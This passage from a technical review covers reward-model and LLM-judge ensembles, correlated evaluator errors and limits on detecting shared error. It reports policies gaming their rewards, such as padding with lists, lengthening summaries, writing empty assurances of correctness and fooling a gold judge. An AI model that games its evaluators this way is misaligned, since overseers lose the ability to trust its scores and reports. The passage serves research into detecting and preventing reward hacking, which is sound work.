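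A more ambitious approach models what the judges have in common. If several judges favour long answers, their scores rise together with length as well as with quality, so a high average may partly reflect length. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a mixture of the answer's quality, shared influences such as length (confounders) and the judge's own noise. The method uses the way the judges' scores vary together to separate links between a few particular judges from broad patterns across many. It assumes that the strongest broad pattern is quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that pattern.

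A second version of CARE handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups whose errors seem unrelated once quality and the confounder are fixed, then estimates quality and the confounder from how the groups' verdicts coincide. This resembles the earlier calculation of three voters' accuracies from how often they agree.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 fairly small judges. The first version had the lowest error on all six datasets that called for numerical scores. Its largest improvement was 26.8% over a majority vote, which is a crude way to combine numbers. On the same data, it improved on a simple average by 9%. The second version beat every older method on five of the six datasets of verdicts and preferences. The first version did worse than a majority vote on three of those six, so using an unsuitable model of the confounders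 can be worse than using none.

CARE also accepted some crude fake answers less often than a majority vote of the judges did. The majority accepted a bare semicolon as correct 44% of the time, and CARE never did. For the single word "Solution", the rates were 56% for the majority and 37% for CARE. These fake answers were fixed, which makes this an easier test than selecting the best of n answers by CARE's own score.

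CARE's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If a shared bias toward length were stronger, CARE would treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges most influenced by it. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify which pattern reflects quality, a distinction the scores alone cannot make.

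### Same correlations, different results

Chen proves that the average correlation, or even a complete list of pairwise correlations, does not determine how often three or more models fail together. In an example with three voters answering yes-or-no questions, each voter is wrong 30% of the time, and each pair is wrong together 15% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. Every pair then has an error correlation of 0.29, and the three voters count as 1.9 effective votes.

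Let t be the probability that all three are wrong. Each pair's 15% includes those cases, so a given pair is wrong while the third voter is right with probability 0.15 − t. There are three pairs, so exactly two voters are wrong with probability 0.45 − 3t. The majority is wrong when two or three voters are, which has probability

(0.45 − 3t) + t = 0.45 − 2t.

Nothing in the pairwise figures fixes t, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.15. These are the two extremes:

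| | All three never wrong together | All three wrong together as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| No voter wrong | 55% | 40% |
| Exactly one wrong | 0% | 45% |
| Exactly two wrong | 45% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 15% |
| Majority wrong | 45% | 15% |

With the same correlations, a majority vote can therefore halve a single voter's error rate or raise it by half. The majority does better when all three voters fail together more often. A triple failure puts the shared errors of all three pairs on one question, whereas separate pair failures spread them over three questions and make the majority wrong on each. Unanimous votes, however, are always right in the panel with the worse majority and right only 73% of the time in the panel with the better one.

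The effective number of votes can also fail to reflect an improvement in a panel's closest decisions. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, studied panels that judged computer code and replaced one judge's vote with evidence from running tests. The effective number hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on decisions with a one-vote margin, the only ones that replacing a single vote can alter.

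Chen recommends directly measuring how often every model is wrong on the same question, because no method that picks one of their answers can be right in those cases. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, with an uncertainty range of 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The best model solved 84% of the problems. Choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have raised that to 95%, a gain of only 11 percentage points.

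How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the question format. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, perhaps because some model in so large a group is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models, all of them were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). Language-model judges graded these free responses, and the figure ranged from 4% to 24% depending on how many judges had to accept an answer.

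The nine judges in Kohli's panel were all wrong on the same 5.1% of the MNLI items, so at least one judge chose the right label on almost 95%. The majority chose it only 72% of the time. In most of the panel's errors, therefore, at least one judge was right but was outvoted.

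## Reward-model ensembles used to select answers and train language models

Scoring answers reliably is harder for a reward-model ensemble than for Kohli's judges, whose items were not chosen to mislead them, because best-of-n selection and training both favour answers that the ensemble overrates. Experiments since 2022 have shown that an ensemble usually selects better answers than a single reward model, but that training can still exploit the errors its members share.

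### Disagreement that barely tracked error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to train a reward model with fewer human judgements. They had about 93,000 training comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A human label should be more informative for a pair of summaries if an ensemble's members disagree about which one people would prefer.

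Each member started from the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each member a new final layer with random starting weights, then trained the whole network on a random half of the comparisons, counting each one twice. The program then drew 16 comparisons at a time and obtained the human label for the one on which the members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on comparisons picked at random. Two other ways of picking comparisons did no better.

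To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. This let them separate two kinds of uncertainty. Some pairs are close calls on which people would disagree however much data the model had. On others the model hasn't learned enough, and only this second kind of uncertainty should make the ensemble's members disagree. They compared the spread of the members' predictions with the size of the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, the spread accounted for just 13% of the variation in error, so members often agreed on predictions that were badly wrong.

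Gleave and Irving suspected the problem was that all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of comparisons leaves the members close to that model, which makes them accurate but also similar. An earlier ensemble method for simulated robots and Atari games had reduced the need for human labels in about three quarters of the tasks, but it didn't start from a pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models separately, which would take much more compute, but didn't test this. They also studied only summaries, where picking comparisons at random may be unusually hard to improve on.

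### A larger model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimisation requires an estimate of true quality at every stage of training, and human ratings would be too expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) instead used a method introduced by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more, they also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped.

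Their ensembles usually had five members, all trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. The members differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order in which they saw the data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, rₘ:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the m scores
- the mean minus a constant c times the variance of the scores, which penalises disagreement.

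Suppose four members give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give a rival answer 2.5. The first answer has a mean of 3, a minimum of 2 and a variance of 4. With c = 0.5, its penalised score is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The rival scores 2.5 under all three rules. The mean therefore selects the first answer, while the minimum and the penalised score select the rival. If all five members had given the first answer 7 points, every rule would have selected it.

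Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500. With proxies of 44 million parameters and clean labels, all three ensembles had final gold scores about 30% higher than the average single proxy's. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward score, which depend on where the scale's zero lies. In the noisy case, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices higher than those of single proxies on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule combined the scores. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate rose to 73.8% for the penalised score and 72.3% for the mean.

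Reinforcement learning was a harder test, because it can move the policy towards answers it would almost never have written before. Without a penalty for drifting from the original policy, both conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final score. With noisy labels and the largest proxies, policies trained on the penalised score won 63.1% of comparisons against policies trained on single proxies, and those trained on the mean won 56.2%.

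Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the members' scores during training on noisy labels. It grew to about two and a half times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but rose by only about 20% when the policy trained on the penalised score. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from answers on which the members disagreed.

Accuracy on held-out data did not predict which individual proxy reward models were safe to optimise. The one with the worst validation loss was not overoptimised in best-of-n selection, while others with lower losses were. An ensemble at least lets a developer avoid relying on a single proxy. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four noticeably improved the results, but adding a fifth helped little.

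### Five pretraining runs and 25 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text the model read. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models from one pretraining run, while a pretraining ensemble combines one from each of the five runs.

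The policy summarised Reddit posts, continued conversations as a helpful assistant, and summarised news articles. For the first two tasks, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, they judged whether each summary was consistent with its article.

To make the members' scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty for each training pair of

0.01 × (r(A) + r(B))².

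Scores of 12 and 10 predict the same preference as scores of 1 and −1, but only the first pair incurs a penalty (4.84), so training centres each pair near zero. The news task did not need this adjustment because its reward models learned from labels on individual texts.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for Reddit summaries agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. The average score from the model making the selection rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the selected summaries 2.63, confirming 89% of the apparent gain, while those from other runs gave them 2.35, confirming 76%. Models from the same run shared more of the selecting model's errors and so were worse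 at exposing them.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the answer selected from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies to an ordinary answer from the original policy. Each ensemble member had 3 billion parameters.

| Score used for selection | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Assistant, fine-tuning ensemble | Assistant, pretraining ensemble |
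|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The average single reward model scored 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant replies. On summaries, a fine-tuning ensemble therefore removed about a seventh of the single model's losses, and a pretraining ensemble removed about a third. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, although most of the losses remained even with separate pretraining.

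A developer could also spend the computation on one larger reward model. An ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each won 85.0% of the summary comparisons, while a single model with 3 billion parameters won 85.3%. On assistant replies, the ensemble did slightly better, winning 79.2% to the single model's 77.9%. But an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on both tasks. An ensemble is therefore most attractive to a developer who already has the largest reward model available.

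The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest members with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single reward models. The pretraining ensembles' lead over fine-tuning ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

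Under reinforcement learning, the differences were much larger. These are the T5 judge's average scores for assistant policies trained on the smallest reward models, with ensembles that took the mean:

| Weight of the drift penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

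With a strong penalty, the policy stayed close to its starting point, and the choice of reward made little difference. As the penalty weakened, quality collapsed first for the single reward model and then for the fine-tuning ensemble. The pretraining ensemble declined least, but its score also fell when the penalty weight dropped from 0.05 to 0.025. Pretraining ensembles with larger members showed no such fall when scored by the T5 judge. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same data misses some of it.

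### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the trained policies' outputs for changes that the scores had not shown. They found five, and each appeared both in policies trained on a pretraining ensemble and in policies trained on a single reward model.

Lists made up about 8% of assistant replies in the human comparisons, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected replies. After training, they made up about half of the replies from the policy trained on the ensemble and from those trained on three of its five members. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with little detail is less likely to contradict the article, so the members could all reward vagueness as consistency. Ensembles also improved the judge's scores only slightly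 on this task.

These habits exaggerate patterns the reward models could have learned from their data. For example, annotators slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and the summaries they preferred also copied a little more. Lists are harder to explain, since annotators had no visible preference for them.

An ensemble's members disagree most about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training can change how an answer is judged. Far from the training data, they may all continue the same trend. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra sentence. One extra sentence then adds 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and ten add 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. For ten sentences, the mean minus the standard deviation is 8.6 points and the minimum is 8, so a policy trained on either score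 would still learn to write more. Subtracting half the variance would stop this only after 50 extra sentences, because the variance grows with the square of the length. If one member subtracted points for length, the minimum would fall with the first extra sentence. The conservative rules therefore depend on at least one member having learned a different trend.

Adding more reward models of the same kind does not provide that different trend. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy keeps its gains if the reward it trains on is close enough to the true one, and derives how quickly averaging reward models reduces hacking. But averaging cannot remove a bias towards longer answers that every model shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also acknowledges this limit.

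### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can effectively counter overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues later concluded that ensembles reduce it but do not eliminate it. All of Coste and colleagues' ensemble members came from one pretrained model, the kind of ensemble that did worse in the later study, so more diverse members cannot explain the earlier study's more optimistic result.

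The labels are a more likely reason. When a gold model defines quality, its biases count as quality, so if it favours long answers, a policy that learns to write them has improved by definition. Coste and colleagues' artificial noise may also have been easier to handle than human error. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour any style of answer, so they give the ensemble members no shared bias for a policy to exploit. Human annotators may consistently prefer long or confidently phrased answers, and every member trained on their choices can learn that preference.

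The two groups also looked for different things. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold model's score, which would not have revealed a bad habit that the gold model also scored highly. Their published sample answers include some to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. A policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it ran out of space. Policies trained on the conservative ensembles avoided the repetition, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. The policies were small models with limited knowledge, so these mistakes are not necessarily reward hacking, but they show that a policy with a better score can still give bad answers.

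The two studies' scores are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning, and that a drift penalty helped. They differed more on how to combine the members' scores. The conservative rules did best in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments. In Eisenstein and colleagues' results, the mean was usually at or near the top, except when smaller members scored summaries, where the conservative rules were slightly ahead. One plausible explanation is that the conservative rules help when individual members make large errors of their own, but that the minimum and the penalties discard useful information and offer little protection when the members are better and mostly share their remaining errors.

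Ensembles did less well in a later gold-model experiment. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the worst-case and penalised scores from ensembles of four reward models, and the policy still overoptimised. Artificial labels therefore do not guarantee that ensembles will succeed.

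### Cheaper ensembles

Each reward model added to an ensemble increases the computation needed to score an answer. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed an ensemble of four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each. The ensemble took four times as long to train as a single model and 4.04 times as long to score a batch of answers.

Researchers have tried three main ways to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs. In two of them, the members share much of one network. The members can differ only in the final layer, which turns the network's features into a score, or each can have a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights that adjusts many layers. Fu and Xue cite a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers, which fits the idea that members need to be able to differ somewhat.

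The third way, called WARM, averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores. A developer trains several reward models, averages each weight across them, and runs the resulting single network. Its output would equal the mean of the scores for a linear model but only approximates it for a deep network, and the method generally requires models that started from the same pretrained weights. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that researchers had tested adapters and weight averaging only on members with the same pretraining. These methods therefore give up the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

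Fu and Xue copy some layers of a single reward model into eight "experts", train these to handle different kinds of input, and then merge them into a network of the original size. Training takes twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring takes no longer. They compared policies trained on the merged model with policies trained on four-member ensembles, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The best version beat the ensemble mean on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. It beat the worst-case ensemble by 28.3% to 11.5% and the penalised ensemble by 23.9% to 13.7%. Another version lost to the mean by 11.8% to 17.1%.

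The results are encouraging for efficiency but less so for reward hacking, since the gold scores of policies trained on the merged model also fell after peaking. The reward models in the comparison were also weak. On one test of helpfulness, an ordinary single model picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the ensemble mean did so 55.0% of the time.

### Other remedies in 2025 and 2026

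Several recent methods try to keep a single reward model reliable instead of adding models to an ensemble. Dai and colleagues first checked where a reward model goes wrong. They trained it both to score the answers in its training data and to predict the next word in them. An answer counts as unsupported if it contains a word to which the model assigns a near-zero probability at that point. On pairs of supported answers, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time. Agreement fell to 58.1% on pairs with unsupported answers, which became more common as training went on.

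This helps explain why ensembles work poorly late in training. Even if five members were each right 58.1% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right only 65% of the time, well below the accuracy of one reward model on familiar answers. Dai and colleagues instead give unsupported words the lowest possible value during training, so that the policy learns to avoid them. In their experiments, the gold score kept rising under this method, while most of the alternatives, including both kinds of ensemble, overoptimised. But the method still relies on the reward model for familiar text, so it may not stop a policy from doubling the length of its summaries if every added word is ordinary in its context.

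Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need neither extra reward models nor the data behind the existing one. In the kind of training they study, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Those that score above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely, so an error does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an answer to the other side:

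Δ = |A| / d,

where A is the answer's score minus the group's average and d is the distance between the answer's internal features and the group's average features. They then multiply the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is.

If two answers both lead the average by 0.5 points, one with d = 2 and the other with d = 10, their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the first keeps 84% of its influence and the second, more unusual answer keeps only 20%. On Reddit summaries and general instructions, this method had a higher win rate in most settings than a penalised ensemble and Dai and colleagues' method, as judged by a gold model. But the unusual answer would keep 92% of its influence if it led by 5 points, so the method offers little protection against an answer that the reward model overrates by a wide margin.

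*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public reward models on matched pairs of answers, one sound and one altered to exploit a known weakness. The 13 kinds of alteration included invented authority, missing caveats and polished writing that hides a mistake. The models' average rates of preferring the sound answer ranged from 68% to 84%, but each model had weak spots. When the altered answer had lost its caveats, one model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time, and another 77%.

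Their results offer some hope for ensembles of unrelated reward models. No alteration fooled more than two of the eight models on most of its pairs, so the others could often have outvoted them. But the pairs were fixed, whereas training a policy against an ensemble would favor any answers that fool the whole group. Liu and colleagues repair each reward model separately. They take pairs on which the model prefers the altered answer, find the average difference between the two answers' internal features, and remove that direction from the weights that produce the score. This raised the preference for sound answers by 21 percentage points on the targeted alterations. The method requires examples of an exploit, so it cannot fix one that nobody has noticed.

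Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether training would expose a weakness shared by evaluators from different developers. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to solve grade-school arithmetic problems without seeing the answers. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. At first the model served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

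Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from the model itself and three other evaluators, one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Because the rewards are log probabilities, a single low probability reduces the average considerably. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the average is −1.16, lower than the −0.69 from four evaluators at 50%. The reward was smoother than before, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. This gaming occurred even though the evaluators had more varied origins than Eisenstein and colleagues' five pretraining runs.

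Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers worked better. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training when the evaluator saw the answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it saw only 1%. Correct answers are easy to provide in arithmetic, because each problem has one answer that a program can check. For summaries or advice, a developer would need careful human judgements instead, and Rentschler and Roberts's experiment does not show how many would be enough.

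## What disagreement among evaluators can and cannot reveal

Rentschler and Roberts had more success giving an evaluator some correct answers than averaging four evaluators. Afrin and Shihab help explain why in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, where they prove that an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share, however many members it has. Some evidence of quality must therefore come from outside the ensemble.

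### Shared and private error

Afrin and Shihab treat the score that a member gives an answer as the sum of three parts:

score = quality + offset + error.

The offset is the amount by which a member overrates or underrates every answer to a given prompt, so it can't change which answer wins. The error varies from answer to answer, and in the simplest case it has two unrelated parts. The shared error, c, is the same for every member, and the private error, u, is specific to one member. For example, if all the members overrate long answers by two points, that is shared error, and if one of them also underrates answers with bullet points, that is private error.

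Averaging the scores of m members shrinks the private errors but not the shared one, so the variance of the averaged error is

v = Var(c) + Var(u)/m,

which is the earlier formula for correlated voters in another form.

To measure disagreement, subtract the average score from each member's score, square the differences and average them. Quality and shared error are in every member's score and also in the average, so the subtraction removes both. If the members have equal offsets, only the private errors remain, and the expected disagreement is

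D = Var(u) × (m − 1)/m.

Disagreement among evaluators measures only the errors that averaging reduces. This fits Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement among reward models built from one pretrained model predicted their error poorly.

High disagreement can also be harmless. If one of two members scores every answer to a prompt three points higher than the other, the gap adds 2.25 to the disagreement on each answer but doesn't affect the ranking.

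### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Suppose three members score two answers to the same prompt. Two quite different explanations fit the scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 8, 7, 6 | 4, 6, 5 |
| Private errors under both explanations | +1, 0, −1 | −1, +1, 0 |
| First explanation: quality | 7 | 5 |
| First explanation: shared error | 0 | 0 |
| Second explanation: quality | 5 | 7 |
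| Second explanation: shared error | +2 | −2 |

Under the first explanation, the ensemble correctly chooses A. Under the second, A is the worse answer and wins only because all three members overrate it. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases.

The general proof has the same structure:

1. Choose any amount h for each answer. In the example, h is −2 for A and +2 for B.
2. Add h to the answer's quality and subtract h from every member's error.
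3. Each score is the sum of quality, offset and error, so h cancels and every score stays the same.

Anything calculated from the scores also stays the same, including their average, spread and correlations between members. Adding members or answers doesn't help, because h cancels in every new score too. Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero over the possible answers, so that the errors also average zero, but many choices of h that meet this requirement can still reverse a ranking.

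Methods that work without an answer key, such as Dawid and Skene's and CARE, overcome this limit only by making assumptions about what the judges share. These may be reasonable for a particular task, but the scores cannot confirm them.

### How far the best of n can be overrated

Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how far best-of-n selection can exploit an ensemble's averaged error. Write zₖ for that error on candidate k, and leave out the offset. The limit rests on three assumptions:

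- The members' scores are on a common scale.
- Before selection, each candidate's averaged error is zero on average.
- Large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the expected value of exp(t × zₖ) is at most exp(t²v/2) for every number t. Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian and v their variance proxy.

The candidates' errors need not be independent of each other. The ensemble cannot overrate its chosen answer by more than the largest error among the n candidates, so it is enough to limit that largest error:

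1. For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is one of the n terms exp(t × z₁), …, exp(t × zₙ). All the terms are positive, so it is no larger than their sum.
2. Each term has an expected value of at most exp(t²v/2), so the expected value of exp(t × largest error) is at most n × exp(t²v/2).
3. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t then shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln n)/t + tv/2.
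4. This expression is smallest when t = √(2 ln n / v), where it equals √(2v ln n).

The ensemble therefore overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2v ln n) on average. By a similar argument, the chosen answer is worse than the best candidate by at most twice this amount on average.

A hypothetical example has two panels of five members. Every member's error has a variance of 1, but the correlation between members' errors is 0.1 in one panel and 0.8 in the other. Each panel chooses the best of 32 candidates.

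| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreement | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Variance of the averaged error, v | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Upper limit on expected overrating | 1.39 | 2.41 |
| Expected overrating in a normal model | 0.51 | 1.28 |

The panel with less disagreement looks more reliable but is easier to exploit. Its limit on overrating is 2.41, only slightly below the 2.63 for a single evaluator. The last row assumes that quality also has a variance of 1, that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and that the candidates are independent. The actual overrating in this model is well below the limit, because part of the winner's score usually comes from real quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of similar models, average overrating never exceeded 56% of the limit.

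This comparison keeps the size of each member's errors fixed, but real evaluators may also agree because they are accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with five small open-weight models. On a general test of answer quality, the frontier judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, against 0.20 for the small models. The frontier majority was still right 93% of the time because its members made so few errors, while the small models' majority was right 70.5% of the time. On a set of safety comparisons, the frontier judges' average accuracy was 71% and the small models' was 65%. But their error correlations were 0.60 and 0.29, and the frontier majority scored 68%, one point below the small models' majority. Evaluators can therefore show low disagreement when their errors are small or when they share the same errors.

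Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the exploitation of errors grows only slowly as the search gets larger. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises the limit by 41%. But an ensemble may have a rare weakness, such as a phrase that makes every member give a useless answer the highest score. Such errors can be much larger than a normal distribution with the same variance would predict, and a large enough search may find one.

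The limit is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to choose which candidates to try next, but only if the errors on new candidates still average zero given everything seen so far. Training moves the policy towards answers the ensemble overrates, so this condition can easily fail.

### A test on 320 mathematics problems

Afrin and Shihab also tested five public reward models on 320 grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem. They used 120 problems to fit the combination rules, 80 to estimate a guarantee and 120 for the final test. They tried all 31 possible panels of one to five reward models on the same candidates, so the comparison of panel sizes did not depend on which models were chosen for each size.

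Ensembles reduced overrating more clearly than they improved the chosen answers. On average, the panel of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated its choices by 0.107 points less (range 0.080 to 0.139).

The next table shows how often each rule chose a correct answer from the 32 candidates when it had all five reward models available:

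| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the errors' covariances | 10.8% |

No rule clearly beat the plain mean. With 120 test problems, the difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is a single problem. Every alternative except the covariance weights overrated its choices more than the mean did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts. For each of eight fact-checking collections, a program used 100 human-labelled examples to choose among four voting rules, and it chose the plain majority every time.

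The test covered one kind of task and a very weak policy, with only about 3% of candidates correct. About 37% of the test problems had at least one correct candidate, and the panel of five, using a plain mean, found one in little more than a quarter of those cases. A stronger policy would make different mistakes and might exploit the reward models differently.

The 80 certification problems were meant to provide a guarantee that did not assume sub-Gaussian errors. The guarantee needs only a known range for the scores, an estimate of v and an allowance for sampling error. The median estimate of v was 0.017, but the allowance was about 0.61, more than 30 times as large. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates, the guarantee was no tighter than the bound set by the range of the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000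 pairs of answers instead of 80.

### What an anchor adds

An anchor, such as an exact test or a careful human check, can distinguish between the two explanations in the earlier table. If it shows that answer B is better than answer A, the explanation with no shared error must be wrong. For advice or essays, developers often use a stronger model as the anchor, but its scores also contain errors.

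Suppose the anchor estimates an answer's quality with an error η. Each ensemble member's measured error is its score minus the anchor's estimate, which equals the member's own error minus η. Every member's measured error contains the same −η, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that the members share. If the anchor's error is unrelated to theirs and has variance τ², it raises the measured variance of the averaged error from v to v + τ². It doesn't change the disagreement among members, so disagreement can't reveal it.

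Two anchors can remove this noise. Let z be the ensemble's averaged error and let the anchors' errors be η₁ and η₂. Measure z against each anchor and multiply the results:

(z − η₁)(z − η₂) = z² − zη₁ − zη₂ + η₁η₂.

If all the errors average zero and the anchors' errors are unrelated to z and to each other, the last three terms average zero. The remaining term, z², averages to the variance a developer wants. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

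The method fails if the anchors' mistakes are related to each other or to the ensemble's. Noise common to both anchors still looks like the ensemble's shared error, because the product of their noise terms, η₁η₂, no longer averages zero. An anchor that shares the ensemble's own mistake hides it. If both overrate long answers by two points, subtracting the anchor's estimate removes those two points, and the ensemble appears to have no bias towards length.

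Choosing anchors from different model families does not guarantee that their errors are unrelated. Afrin and Shihab compared a reward model based on Llama with one based on Mistral and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one must therefore have been a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where exact answers are least available. The two-anchor correction has so far worked only in simulation.

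### Anchors that fail along with the evaluators

A developer may be able to notice when training goes wrong without knowing an anchor's exact error. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared a training judge with a stronger "gold" judge from another model family every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores kept rising and the gold judge's did not, the policy was probably exploiting the training judge. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down without creating or hiding this divergence.

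This works for the same reason that offsets do not affect selection. But an anchor's bias can depend on the answer. If both judges overrate confident writing, both curves rise as the policy learns to sound confident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, cites an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to produce outputs that also fooled the gold judge. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

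Judges can also share errors because of the instructions they are given. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. The researchers then compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

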